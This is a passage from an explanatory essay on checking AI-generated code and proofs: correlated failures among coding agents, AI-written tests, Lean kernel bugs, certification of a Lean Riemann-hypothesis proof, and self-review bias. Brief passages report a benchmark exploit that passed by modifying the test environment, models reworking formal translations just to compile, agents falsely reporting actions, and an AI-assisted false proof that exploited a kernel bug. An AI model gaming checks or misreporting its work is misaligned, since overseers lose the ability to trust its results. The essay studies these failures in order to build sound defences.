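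The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would hold for other programs. But they noted that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

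### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to a million more.

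| | Knight and Leveson: students | Ron and colleagues: coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Most failures by one program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests that two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number predicted by independence | 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs were more reliable on the whole, and none of the 11 from Codex failed. But the programs that did fail tended to fail together. Observed joint failures were 3.7 times the number predicted, and this ratio understates the tendency because the prediction depends heavily on one very bad program. Multiplying that program's 10,469 failures by the failure rates of the others gives about 85 of the 115 predicted joint failures. Within each language the ratio was much higher, from 17 for Python to 155 for Pascal.

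Most of the faulty programs shared one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the *circumcircle*, the circle that passes through all three points, and compared its radius with the limit. But if one angle of the triangle is obtuse, a smaller circle will hold all three points. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) have a circumcircle of radius 13, yet they fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0). With a limit of 6, a program that used the circumcircle would wrongly report that they don't fit.

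Changing the agent or the language did little to prevent such overlap. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same tests. The figure was still 55% for pairs from different agent systems and for pairs in different languages.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. They found a real ambiguity in two conditions about angles, where two reasonable readings give different answers once numbers are rounded. But the circumcircle mistake looks more like bad geometry, since the requirement that points fit inside a circle is clear enough. Knight and Leveson likewise thought that none of the shared faults they examined came from their specification. Shape of Code notes that people often blame the common specification for shared mistakes, but its author knew of no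 published study that had tested this. Whether the specification is to blame matters for review because a reviewer normally works from the same one as the author, and so has the same opportunity to misread it.

### How much voting recovers

Joint failures reduce the value of extra versions but don't eliminate it. In the student experiment, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, according to the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, although some groups did worse than some single programs.

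Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs. The average number of failures fell by about two-thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The reduction was uneven, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and voting easily removes a fault that only one member has. No failures occurred in 68% of groups, compared with 56% of single programs. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419. In each of the three languages, there were also 419 tests that two or more programs failed. Voting therefore seems to have removed nearly all failures except those caused by the common mistake.

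Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the loss on a wider range of problems. They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. Majority voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. With three versions, the share was 43%.

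The result depended heavily on whether the versions came from the same model:

| Five-version groups | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.42 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 |

Comparing mixed groups with single-model groups helps to separate shared difficulty from shared training, which the experiments with the launch program could not do. A hard problem is hard for a mixed group too, so difficulty can explain why mixed groups fell short of 1, but it doesn't readily explain why single-model groups did so much worse. That gap probably comes from habits particular to each model. Telling a model to reason step by step, or to look for an unconventional solution, hardly changed those habits.

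The results also depended on which models were in the group. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash captured 0.69 of the possible gain, while voting made reliability slightly worse for one pair of weak models. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. The best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. Anyone planning to pay for several mediocre versions should first compare them with one good one.

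Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that different test failures often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Two programs can therefore look independent in their test results even though they share a mistake.

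The models in this study are well behind the best of late 2026, and it used problems that models neither mostly solved nor mostly failed. On the other hand, contest problems are short and precisely stated, which Nogueira and colleagues consider the best case for independence. Ambiguous requirements in ordinary software would give models more chances to make the same misreading.

### From a second author to a reviewer

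The experiments measured how often two authors' programs fail on the same input. None of the programs reviewed another, so the results don't directly measure how often a reviewer misses an author's error. How far they apply to review depends on how the reviewer works.

Counts of joint failures between programs apply best to a reviewer that solves the task itself and compares answers, which Zhou and colleagues found model reviewers tend to do. Such a reviewer misses an error only if its own answer is wrong in the same way. Two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs, and a comparison would catch those cases, so the counts are an upper limit on the errors that would escape.

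The student programs show how much the choice of reviewer could matter. If program 20 checked program 8 by comparing outputs, it could miss all 323 of program 8's failures. Program 24, also from Irvine, would catch every one, because it was right on all 323 tests. Program 24 was also more accurate overall, with 260 failures in a million tests to program 20's 936. But program 20 was still right on 99.9% of the tests, so nobody could have told from its overall accuracy how poorly it might check program 8.

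A reviewer that reads the author's solution has to judge a method rather than think of one, which could help or hurt. Someone who would have used the circumcircle out of haste might notice the problem in another person's code, but someone who believes that the circumcircle is the smallest circle around three points would approve it. The experiments with programs don't show which is more common. In Jin and colleagues' study of medical images, which bears directly on reviewers, the models were especially lenient towards their own wrong answers. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether related models fail together when they build, defend and test the same software.

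The results apply least to a reviewer who uses a different kind of check. Several developers, working in three languages, made the circumcircle mistake in their programs, but a program that tried many positions for a circle of the given radius would have found one where the circle contained all three points.

All of these experiments also depended on trusted answers, which came from a reference program or human-written solutions. A program that did what the specification required counted as correct, even if the specification was wrong. In ordinary use, a reviewer seldom has a trusted answer. If the specification is wrong, an author and a reviewer who both follow it will agree on work that nobody wanted. Neither the escape rate nor the coincident-failure ratio includes such errors unless someone checks the specification separately.

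## Stating the claim and using a mechanical checker

Before choosing a reviewer, someone has to write down what a passing review would certify. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) separates three objects for this purpose. The *claim* is what the author says is true. The *artefact* is what a tool runs, such as a script or a formal proof. The *verdict* is what the tool reports about the artefact.

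| Work | Claim | Artefact | Verdict | What the verdict leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The theorem in the paper | A formal statement and proof | "Proof accepted" | Whether the formal statement is the paper's theorem |
| Statistics | The analysis the paper describes | A script | "p < 0.05" | Whether the script used the data, test and corrections described |
| Simulation | The behaviour of a physical system | A model with chosen parameters | "Converged" | Whether the parameters are the ones stated |
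| Software | The code meets the requirement | The code and its tests | "All tests pass" | Whether the tests express the requirement |

An error can occur between the claim and the artefact, or between the artefact and the verdict. A reliable tool prevents only the second kind. If a script analyses the wrong subset of the data, the statistics package will still compute the correct p-value for that subset.

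Agreement between several tools doesn't show that their artefacts match the claim if all the tools received the same misreading of it. Eigner and colleagues therefore fix the list of claims before any tool runs, so that nobody can swap an awkward claim for an easier one. They also require each tool's input to come from the claim itself rather than from another tool's code. Finally, someone states literally what each artefact does, for example "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only", and compares that statement with the claim.

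Some claims have more than one reading. "The largest value is 0.37" may mean exactly 0.37 or a rounded figure, and only the person responsible for the claim can say which is meant. When Eigner and colleagues tried their procedure on an example with two claims, they split an ambiguous claim into two readings, and the tools refuted one reading and proved the other. This was a very small demonstration, but writing down the readings takes little effort.

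### When the formal theorem is not the stated one

*Lean* is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, includes a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement only has to be grammatical to compile.

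People would notice this mistake quickly because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof. If the translation excluded zero but also required n to be a multiple of 4, Lean would accept a proof based on an argument Fermat found, and most of the theorem would remain unproved.

AI translation makes such changes more likely. If the only test is whether Lean accepts the result, a model can keep revising its translation until it compiles, and it passes even if it has replaced the author's argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows this for a proof about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September 2026, where the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

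That finding concerns the written argument. If the formal statement is right, the Lean code proves the theorem even if it takes a different route from the written proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists this result among the theorems formalised in 2026. But a reader can't rely on the Lean code to check whether the written proof is correct. Eigner and colleagues call an artefact *statement-faithful* if it establishes the author's claim and *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's route.

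Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. They show that this problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This rules out a fully automatic checker of translations that works for every text, but an expert can still check one short statement, often easily.

### Tests written by the author of the code

Suppose a shop wants free shipping on orders of $50 or more, and a coding agent misreads this as more than $50. Its code charges shipping on a $50 order. If the agent then writes a test for a $50 order, the test will probably expect the charge, so it will pass even though both the code and the test contradict the requirement.

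Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often AI-written tests miss faults in AI-written code. They had five models write ten solutions to each problem in three programming benchmarks, and kept the solutions that ran but gave wrong answers. Tests detected about 25% of the faults when models wrote them before any code existed, and about 14% when models wrote them after the faulty code. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

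At either rate, a pass adds little confidence that the code is correct. If 80% of an author's code is correct and all the correct code passes, tests that catch 14% of faults raise confidence from 80% to 82%, and tests that catch 25% raise it to 84%. The study understates how well such tests catch ordinary faults, because it left out programs that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and for each problem it kept the fault that was hardest to detect. The comparison between the two conditions is more informative than either percentage, and it suggests that the test writer should work from the requirement, before seeing the code.

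However, writing tests first can't correct a misunderstanding of the requirement. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that were known to trigger the faults. The models' tests still detected at most about 30% of the faults. Since the models already had the right inputs, the problem was presumably the expected answers.

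Models do much better when someone tells them what went wrong. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model received descriptions of 29 real bugs and the patches that fixed them, and its tests caught 20 of the bugs. The projects' existing human-written tests caught five. The comparison favors the model, since people wrote those tests without knowing about the bugs, but it shows that the same kind of model can write a useful test when it has outside information about the fault.

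Tests written by other people have faults too. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the history of SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can fix real software bugs. A screening of 1,699 of its tasks by 93 developers ruled out 68.3%, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. Even so, a year on, the tests for 26 of these tasks still let incorrect fixes pass. One exploit scored 100% without solving any task, because the tests ran in an environment that the agent's code could modify. A mechanical checker therefore has to run where the author can't change it.

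### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* checks whether tests would fail if the code were wrong. A program makes many small changes to the code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered copy, called a *mutant*. If a test fails, it has *killed* the mutant. The share of mutants killed is the *mutation score*.

In the shop example, one mutant would change "more than $50" to "$50 or more". If the tests cover only a $40 order and a $60 order, they pass on both versions, so the mutant survives. The team learns from this that no test covers an order of exactly $50. Someone then has to look up what should happen at $50, and will probably find the original mistake.

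If the agent has written a test that expects a shipping charge on a $50 order, that test fails on the mutant and kills it. The mutation score goes up even though the mutant is the correct program. Mutation testing shows whether the tests detect changes in the code, but not whether the expected answers are right. If a team lets an agent raise its own mutation score, the resulting tests may thoroughly enforce the agent's mistakes. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them, and a score below 100% isn't necessarily a fault.

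Teams can use the idea without special software. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the person directing a coding agent said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." The project deliberately recreated specific failures and confirmed that the corresponding tests failed. Zhang and colleagues reversed the procedure to examine benchmarks' official checkers. They deleted one check from a checker and looked for a wrong solution that now passed. If none did, their collection of wrong solutions had never tested that check.

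The same technique works on other artefacts. Eigner and colleagues change one assumption, constant or piece of data and run the check again. If a theorem supposedly depends on an assumption but its proof still passes without it, the formal version did not use that assumption. The theorem may be stronger than its author thought, or the formal statement may differ from the intended claim.

### Why a proof checker is independent of a model

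In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks whether a proof is valid. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps small enough that each one applies a fixed rule of logic, and the kernel checks that the rule allows the step. A person, a search program or an AI model can propose the proof, and none of them has to be reliable, because a mistake can make the check fail but can't make a false statement pass unless the kernel has a bug.

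The kernel rejects an invalid step even if the step would convince both the author and a model reviewer, because the kernel is not trained and does not judge plausibility. For this reason, Ghanem classes formal and rule-based checkers as different in kind from learned reviewers for the types of fault the checkers cover.

Kernels have bugs, and AI models have become good at finding them. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted the invalid proof because its kernel failed to check one part of an unusual definition, as de Moura explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). De Moura, who created Lean, merged a fix within days.

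The usual protection against a kernel bug is to run a second checker written by someone else, but that failed in this case. A week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, also accepted the false proof. Nanoda's bug was different from the kernel's and had already been fixed in the current version, but the proof was built so that each program failed to reject the part it should have rejected. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied the relevant method from the kernel.

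In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as evidence against second checkers. Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case where a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with one of OpenAI's models had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a separately written checker can reject what the kernel accepts. It only partly answers Paulson, because people were looking for those mistakes and no false theorem had depended on them.

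The Collatz case also shows a limit of the argument from independence. Two checkers with unrelated bugs are very unlikely to both accept an ordinary mistake, but someone who searches for a flawed proof that both wrongly accept may find one. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being told to. But models can now find such bugs, so it makes sense to use current versions of several checkers.

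Since October, Lean has shipped with four checkers besides its official kernel, as de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that the usual set theory is consistent. Anthropic's model Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so nobody has to rely on Claude's claim that it is correct. Bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure.

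### Certifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which control how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, consisting of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

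The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains their reasons. They followed four questions from Buzzard's post the week before: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug.

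The statement was the easiest part, because it already existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months before the proof, and it was part of Mathlib. In ordinary notation, it says of every complex number s:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6, ..., and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The statement leaves out the negative even numbers, where the zeta function is known to be zero. It also leaves out s = 1, where the function has no finite value, because Lean gives every function a value at every input. Neither Alpöge nor Claude chose this wording, and specialists had examined it before anyone had a proof to defend.

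Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran most of the machine checks on the day of the release and published the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate set of checks and describes them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The table combines their results with those of the Lean and Mathlib communities.

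| Check | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all the files | Missing or broken parts | No errors for Sutherland or Rubinstein; dozens of others also succeeded |
| List the axioms used | An unproved assumption | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | An altered definition, for example of the zeta function | All 8,322 files identical |
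| Compare the theorem with a separate copy of the statement | A proof of something else | Two independent tools found an exact match |
| Recheck the proof with other checkers | A bug in Lean's kernel | nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron accepted it |

The list of axioms matters because Lean lets authors assume statements without proving them. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, or mark a difficult step as *sorry*, Lean's word for a gap to fill in later. Both would appear in the list. The three standard axioms are general principles of logic that most of Mathlib relies on.

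A Lean file can also run programs while it compiles, so malicious code in the source could in principle interfere with the check. The final checks therefore used an *export*, a plain record of the proof's steps that contains nothing to execute. The export was about 62 gigabytes. On powerful computers, nanoda checked it in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over 3 minutes.

Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computing steps and passed after Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. Sutherland recorded this separately from a rejection and used a newer version of con-leche. Con-ron had also accepted the proof by the time the communities certified it.

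Claude helped find the proof and was also involved in checking it. It wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The verdicts came from fixed programs, including Lean's kernel and nanoda, which Claude didn't write. Claude's involvement would be a serious objection if the evidence were its opinion of the proof. Sutherland published logs, the exported proof and instructions for checking it again, and the dozens of people who compiled the code produced the same export file.

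### What people still had to read

About twenty lines of code state the release's five theorems, and people still had to read those lines. The statement about the zeta function comes from Mathlib, but Alpöge's release uses its own wording for the extension to a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis itself. For the other theorems, the matching tools could confirm that the code proves the supplied wording, but not that mathematicians would recognise that wording as the extended hypothesis. Rubinstein set out the five statements and explained why they express the intended claims.

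*The Twenty Lines*, an unsigned web page from Artificial Wasteland, removes one clause at a time from the statements and looks at what changes, which is mutation testing applied to a specification. In two of the statements about Dirichlet functions, replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" would let in zeros that the hypothesis is not meant to cover, and the theorem would be false.

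The amount of reading varies greatly between theorems. Mathlib has no definitions for many of the objects in the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof, the meaning of its theorem depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard writes in the Xena post that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most difficult of these. By contrast, a specialist could read the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in one line, which uses definitions that many people already used.

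The checks also don't explain the proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but it is unfinished and leaves thirteen of its steps as hypotheses. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems, about 76,000 lines long. All six checkers accepted it, including two versions of Lean's own kernel. That is enough for anyone who only needs to know that the theorem is true, but mathematicians who want to use the proof's ideas will have to wait for an explanation.

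### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Most AI-generated mathematics has not gone through checks like these. About 45% of the manuscripts that OpenAI published in October came with Lean code, and the three it withdrew over a sign error had none. Lean would normally have caught the error in a complete formal proof, because the wrong sign would have made a later step fail.

The withdrawals are weak evidence for this. All three came from a single mistake, and even if Lean code made no difference, a mistake would fall among the manuscripts without Lean code slightly more than half the time. The way Lean's kernel works is a better reason to trust a formal proof.

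Lean code attached to a paper may prove less than the paper. Of 290 results with code, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code does not even state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI described the files only as code that goes with the papers, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily assume more.

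The formal statements also came from the same release as the proofs, whereas the statement of the Riemann hypothesis had been public for over a year. Someone therefore has to compare each formal statement with its paper. Buzzard saw no reason to expect the code to fail his tests, but on 12 November many of the results had not yet been through them. Until a result has passed those tests, its Lean file shows at most that some theorem is correct.

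### Guarantees with limits

A mechanical checker checks only the properties that someone has stated. This limit is clearer in software than in mathematics, because a program has many requirements and a proof about the program usually covers only a few of them.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses a language called Cedar to write rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, AWS engineers wrote a working model of Cedar in Lean and proved security properties of the model. They then compared the model with the production software by *differential testing*, which means giving both the same inputs and checking whether their outputs differ.

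Suppose one of the proofs shows that the model refuses every possible request that no rule permits. This result applies to the production software only as far as the software behaves like the model, and the tests can show that only for the inputs tested. If a customer writes a rule that gives the wrong employee access to payroll records, the software will grant the access and the proof will still be valid. The proof also doesn't cover how fast the software runs, because that would require stating and proving a separate property.

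A useful certificate for Cedar would therefore name the property, state that the proof covers the model, and describe the tests that connect the model to the product. The phrase "formally verified" alone leaves these details unclear. A certificate for con-leche would likewise need to state that its guarantee depends on set theory being consistent and the compiler working.

Many claims can't be checked by any such tool. A proof checker can't establish whether a drug works, because that depends on facts outside the artefact. Eigner and colleagues place claims that rest on numerical results between those a tool can prove and those it can't check, since a program can strongly support them without proving them.

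Zhang and colleagues had AI agents write checkers for other agents' work. They told these agents to declare a requirement unchecked if the available evidence couldn't show whether it was met, and to prefer the state of the system to the other agent's account of it. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so, but the database will show whether the booking still exists. If the checker can't see the database, its report should list the cancellation as unchecked.

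## Separating the reviewer from the author's session and reasoning

Much AI-generated work can't be verified with a proof checker or database, so someone has to judge it, and the cheapest judge is often the model that wrote it. A team can ask for the review in the conversation where the model did the work, or it can open a new session and paste in only the finished work, which is called *fresh-session review*. This costs slightly more because the model has to read the work again. It keeps the author's earlier reasoning away from the reviewer but doesn't give the reviewer different knowledge.

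### What a shared session passes on

In the shop example, the owner wants free shipping on orders of $50 or more, but early in its session the coding agent writes a plan to charge shipping on orders up to and including $50. It writes code that follows the plan, explains why the code is right and runs a test that passes. If the owner then types "please review your work", the model reads the request after all of that. The code matches the plan, the explanation and the test, so a review that relies on any of them will find nothing wrong. The owner's original sentence is still in the conversation, but the model has already misread it.

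A model that reviews its code in the original session also keeps the role of author. Chat systems label each piece of text as coming from the user or from the model, and in that session the code is labeled as the model's. In a new session, the code arrives in the user's message, as code from anyone else would.

Brilliant argues that long sessions make the problem worse, because each step builds on the mistakes of earlier steps. This is plausible, but Brilliant does not support it with measurements.

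### Asking a model to correct itself

Early experiments on self-review were discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to criticise their own answers and then answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier papers had reported gains, but they had used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was correct, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

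Newer models do better on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of problem. A second pass helped most on logic puzzles that ask for true and false values satisfying a list of conditions, where it removed about 66% of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% correct without changing any correct answers to wrong ones. A model can check this kind of answer by substituting the values back into the conditions.

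The same model gained much less on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Its score rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because it gained slightly more from changing wrong answers than it lost by abandoning 77% of its correct ones. A reviewer that abandons that many correct answers can't tell them from wrong ones.

Models that reason at length before answering seem to do the opposite. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that once such a model reaches a candidate answer, the rest of its reasoning mostly confirms that answer and rarely changes it. If a model has already confirmed its answer at length, asking it to do so again in the same session probably adds little.

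### The same error in someone else's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct themselves because they lack the knowledge. He placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and compared how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The *blind spot* is the proportional drop:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's reply ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

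Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in a user's message would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the errors but didn't. Tsui attributes the blind spot to their training data, in which a typical example contains no self-correction.

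However, the 64.5% applies to errors that Tsui planted. He also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he showed these to the models as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Reasoning models can judge their own work less accurately in the session that produced it than in a new one, even though they had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models fix real software bugs and then rate how correct each fix was. They used the projects' tests to establish which fixes worked. When GPT-5 rated its fixes in a new session, it ranked a working fix above a failing one in about 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when it rated the fix in its next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in one reply. Rating in the same session raised its scores mainly for the fixes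 that failed.

The 99% figure is unlikely to hold for harder reviews, but the drop matters. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias, and the bias didn't depend on telling the model who the author was. In a related test on insecure code, telling the model it had written the code typically moved ratings by less than half a point out of ten when the code appeared in a new session.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when a model rated work it had just produced. In the coding tests, the bias often disappeared when another model had written the work, even if the researchers placed that work in the reviewing model's own turn. Tsui's main test used planted errors, so it could have missed this bias in reasoning models. A team that tests same-session review on prepared examples may underestimate the bias for the same reason.

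Moving the work to a new session avoids this bias and takes little effort. A new session alone may not improve a review much, since *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found no significant advantage over a single review in the original session.

### What a fresh session leaves in place

Jin and colleagues' study of medical images shows that much can go wrong even when the reviewer has never seen the author's session. They tested six models that accept both images and text on five sets of medical questions, such as which organ an image shows or where an abnormality lies. After each model answered the questions, a fresh session of the same model received the image, the question and the proposed answer, without being told who had written it, and judged whether the answer was correct.

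The reviewers accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average. They also leaned towards acceptance in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, where the share of wrong answers they accepted was larger than the share of correct answers they rejected.

The *own-error effect* is a model's extra tendency to accept a wrong answer because it produced that answer. Jin and colleagues estimated it from 122,364 judgements, in which all six models reviewed every wrong answer. The last column of the table shows the odds of a model accepting its own errors divided by the odds of it accepting other models' errors, after adjusting for general leniency.

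| Model | Own wrong answers accepted | Increase in odds for own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 2.4 times |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 3.2 times |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 2.3 times |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 8.5 times |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 5.4 times |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 4.4 times |

Odds ratios exaggerate the difference when acceptance is already common. If a model accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers, odds 2.3 times as high would mean that it accepted 78% of its own, and odds 8.5 times as high would mean 93%.

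The reviewers had no plan to defend and the answers weren't labelled as theirs, so an inherited conversation can't explain the effect. Jin and colleagues don't identify the cause. A model may recognise its own style, or it may find the same wrong answer plausible twice. When the researchers repeated the test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the models favoured their own answers in both groups. The preference was about seven percentage points stronger for wrong answers on average, but the difference ranged from 26 points stronger to seven points weaker across models. A general preference for their own answers therefore probably explains part of the effect.

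Hiding the proposed answer didn't solve the problem either. In another test, each model answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer. It gave the same answer, or one compatible with the same error, in 79.0% of cases and the correct answer in about 8%. Reviewers that answered the question again and compared results accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the question set, which is more than in ordinary review. This suggests that any reviewer that works by solving the task itself may be unreliable.

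A fresh session removes *anchoring*, the pull of an earlier answer on a later judgement, but not the blind spots that come from the model itself. Brilliant also expects a new session to reset shared blind spots only partly. The size of the remaining problem depends on the task. Medical images are a hard case. In a smaller comparison by Jin and colleagues, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images than on medical ones.

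The remaining errors can also accumulate if the author uses the verdicts as feedback. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which a model answered, a fresh session reviewed the answer and the model tried again. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Of the answers that were wrong at the start, 88% received at least one false acceptance.

### Turning a disagreement into a measurement

Jin and colleagues' fix, MirageCheck, gives the reviewer a narrower question. It applies only to answers that an ordinary review has accepted, and it uses the same model throughout, always in fresh sessions.

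Suppose the author says the heart in a chest X-ray is enlarged, and the first review agrees. A new session sees the X-ray and the question but not the author's answer, and says the heart is normal. Voting would be a poor way to choose between the two answers, since neither session has shown that it can read the image. MirageCheck uses the disagreement to work out, in three steps, what to look for.

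In the first step, *Contrast*, the model finds an observable difference between the two answers. It receives both answers but not the X-ray, so it can't yet use the image to argue for either one. Here it might generate a question about how wide the heart is compared with the chest.

In the second step, *Measure*, another session receives the X-ray and that question, but neither answer. It might report that the heart takes up 45% of the width of the chest. MirageCheck then locks this observation so that later steps can't change it.

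The third step, *Bind*, makes the verdict depend on the measurement. A session receives the recorded 45% and the two answers in random order, with nothing to show which was the author's. A heart on a standard X-ray normally takes up less than about half of the chest, so the measurement supports "normal" and MirageCheck withdraws the acceptance. If the measurement had supported "enlarged", the acceptance would have stood.

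The random order matters because a reviewer may accept whatever someone proposes. When the researchers offered Phi-4 two different answers to the same question, one at a time, it accepted both in 187 of 255 cases, including 63 of 68 pairs in which one answer was yes and the other no.

Averaged by model, MirageCheck reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 71% to 45%. The paper's results by question set show a fall from 73% to 40%. The table shows the full trade-off for one question set, PMC-VQA. The last column assumes that the author is right 80% of the time.

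| Type of review | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Confidence after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fresh-session review | 72% | 15% | 82% |
| Same, with some acceptances withdrawn at random | 66% | 23% | 82% |
| Same, with acceptances withdrawn if a new solution disagrees | 65% | 19% | 83% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 31% | 87% |

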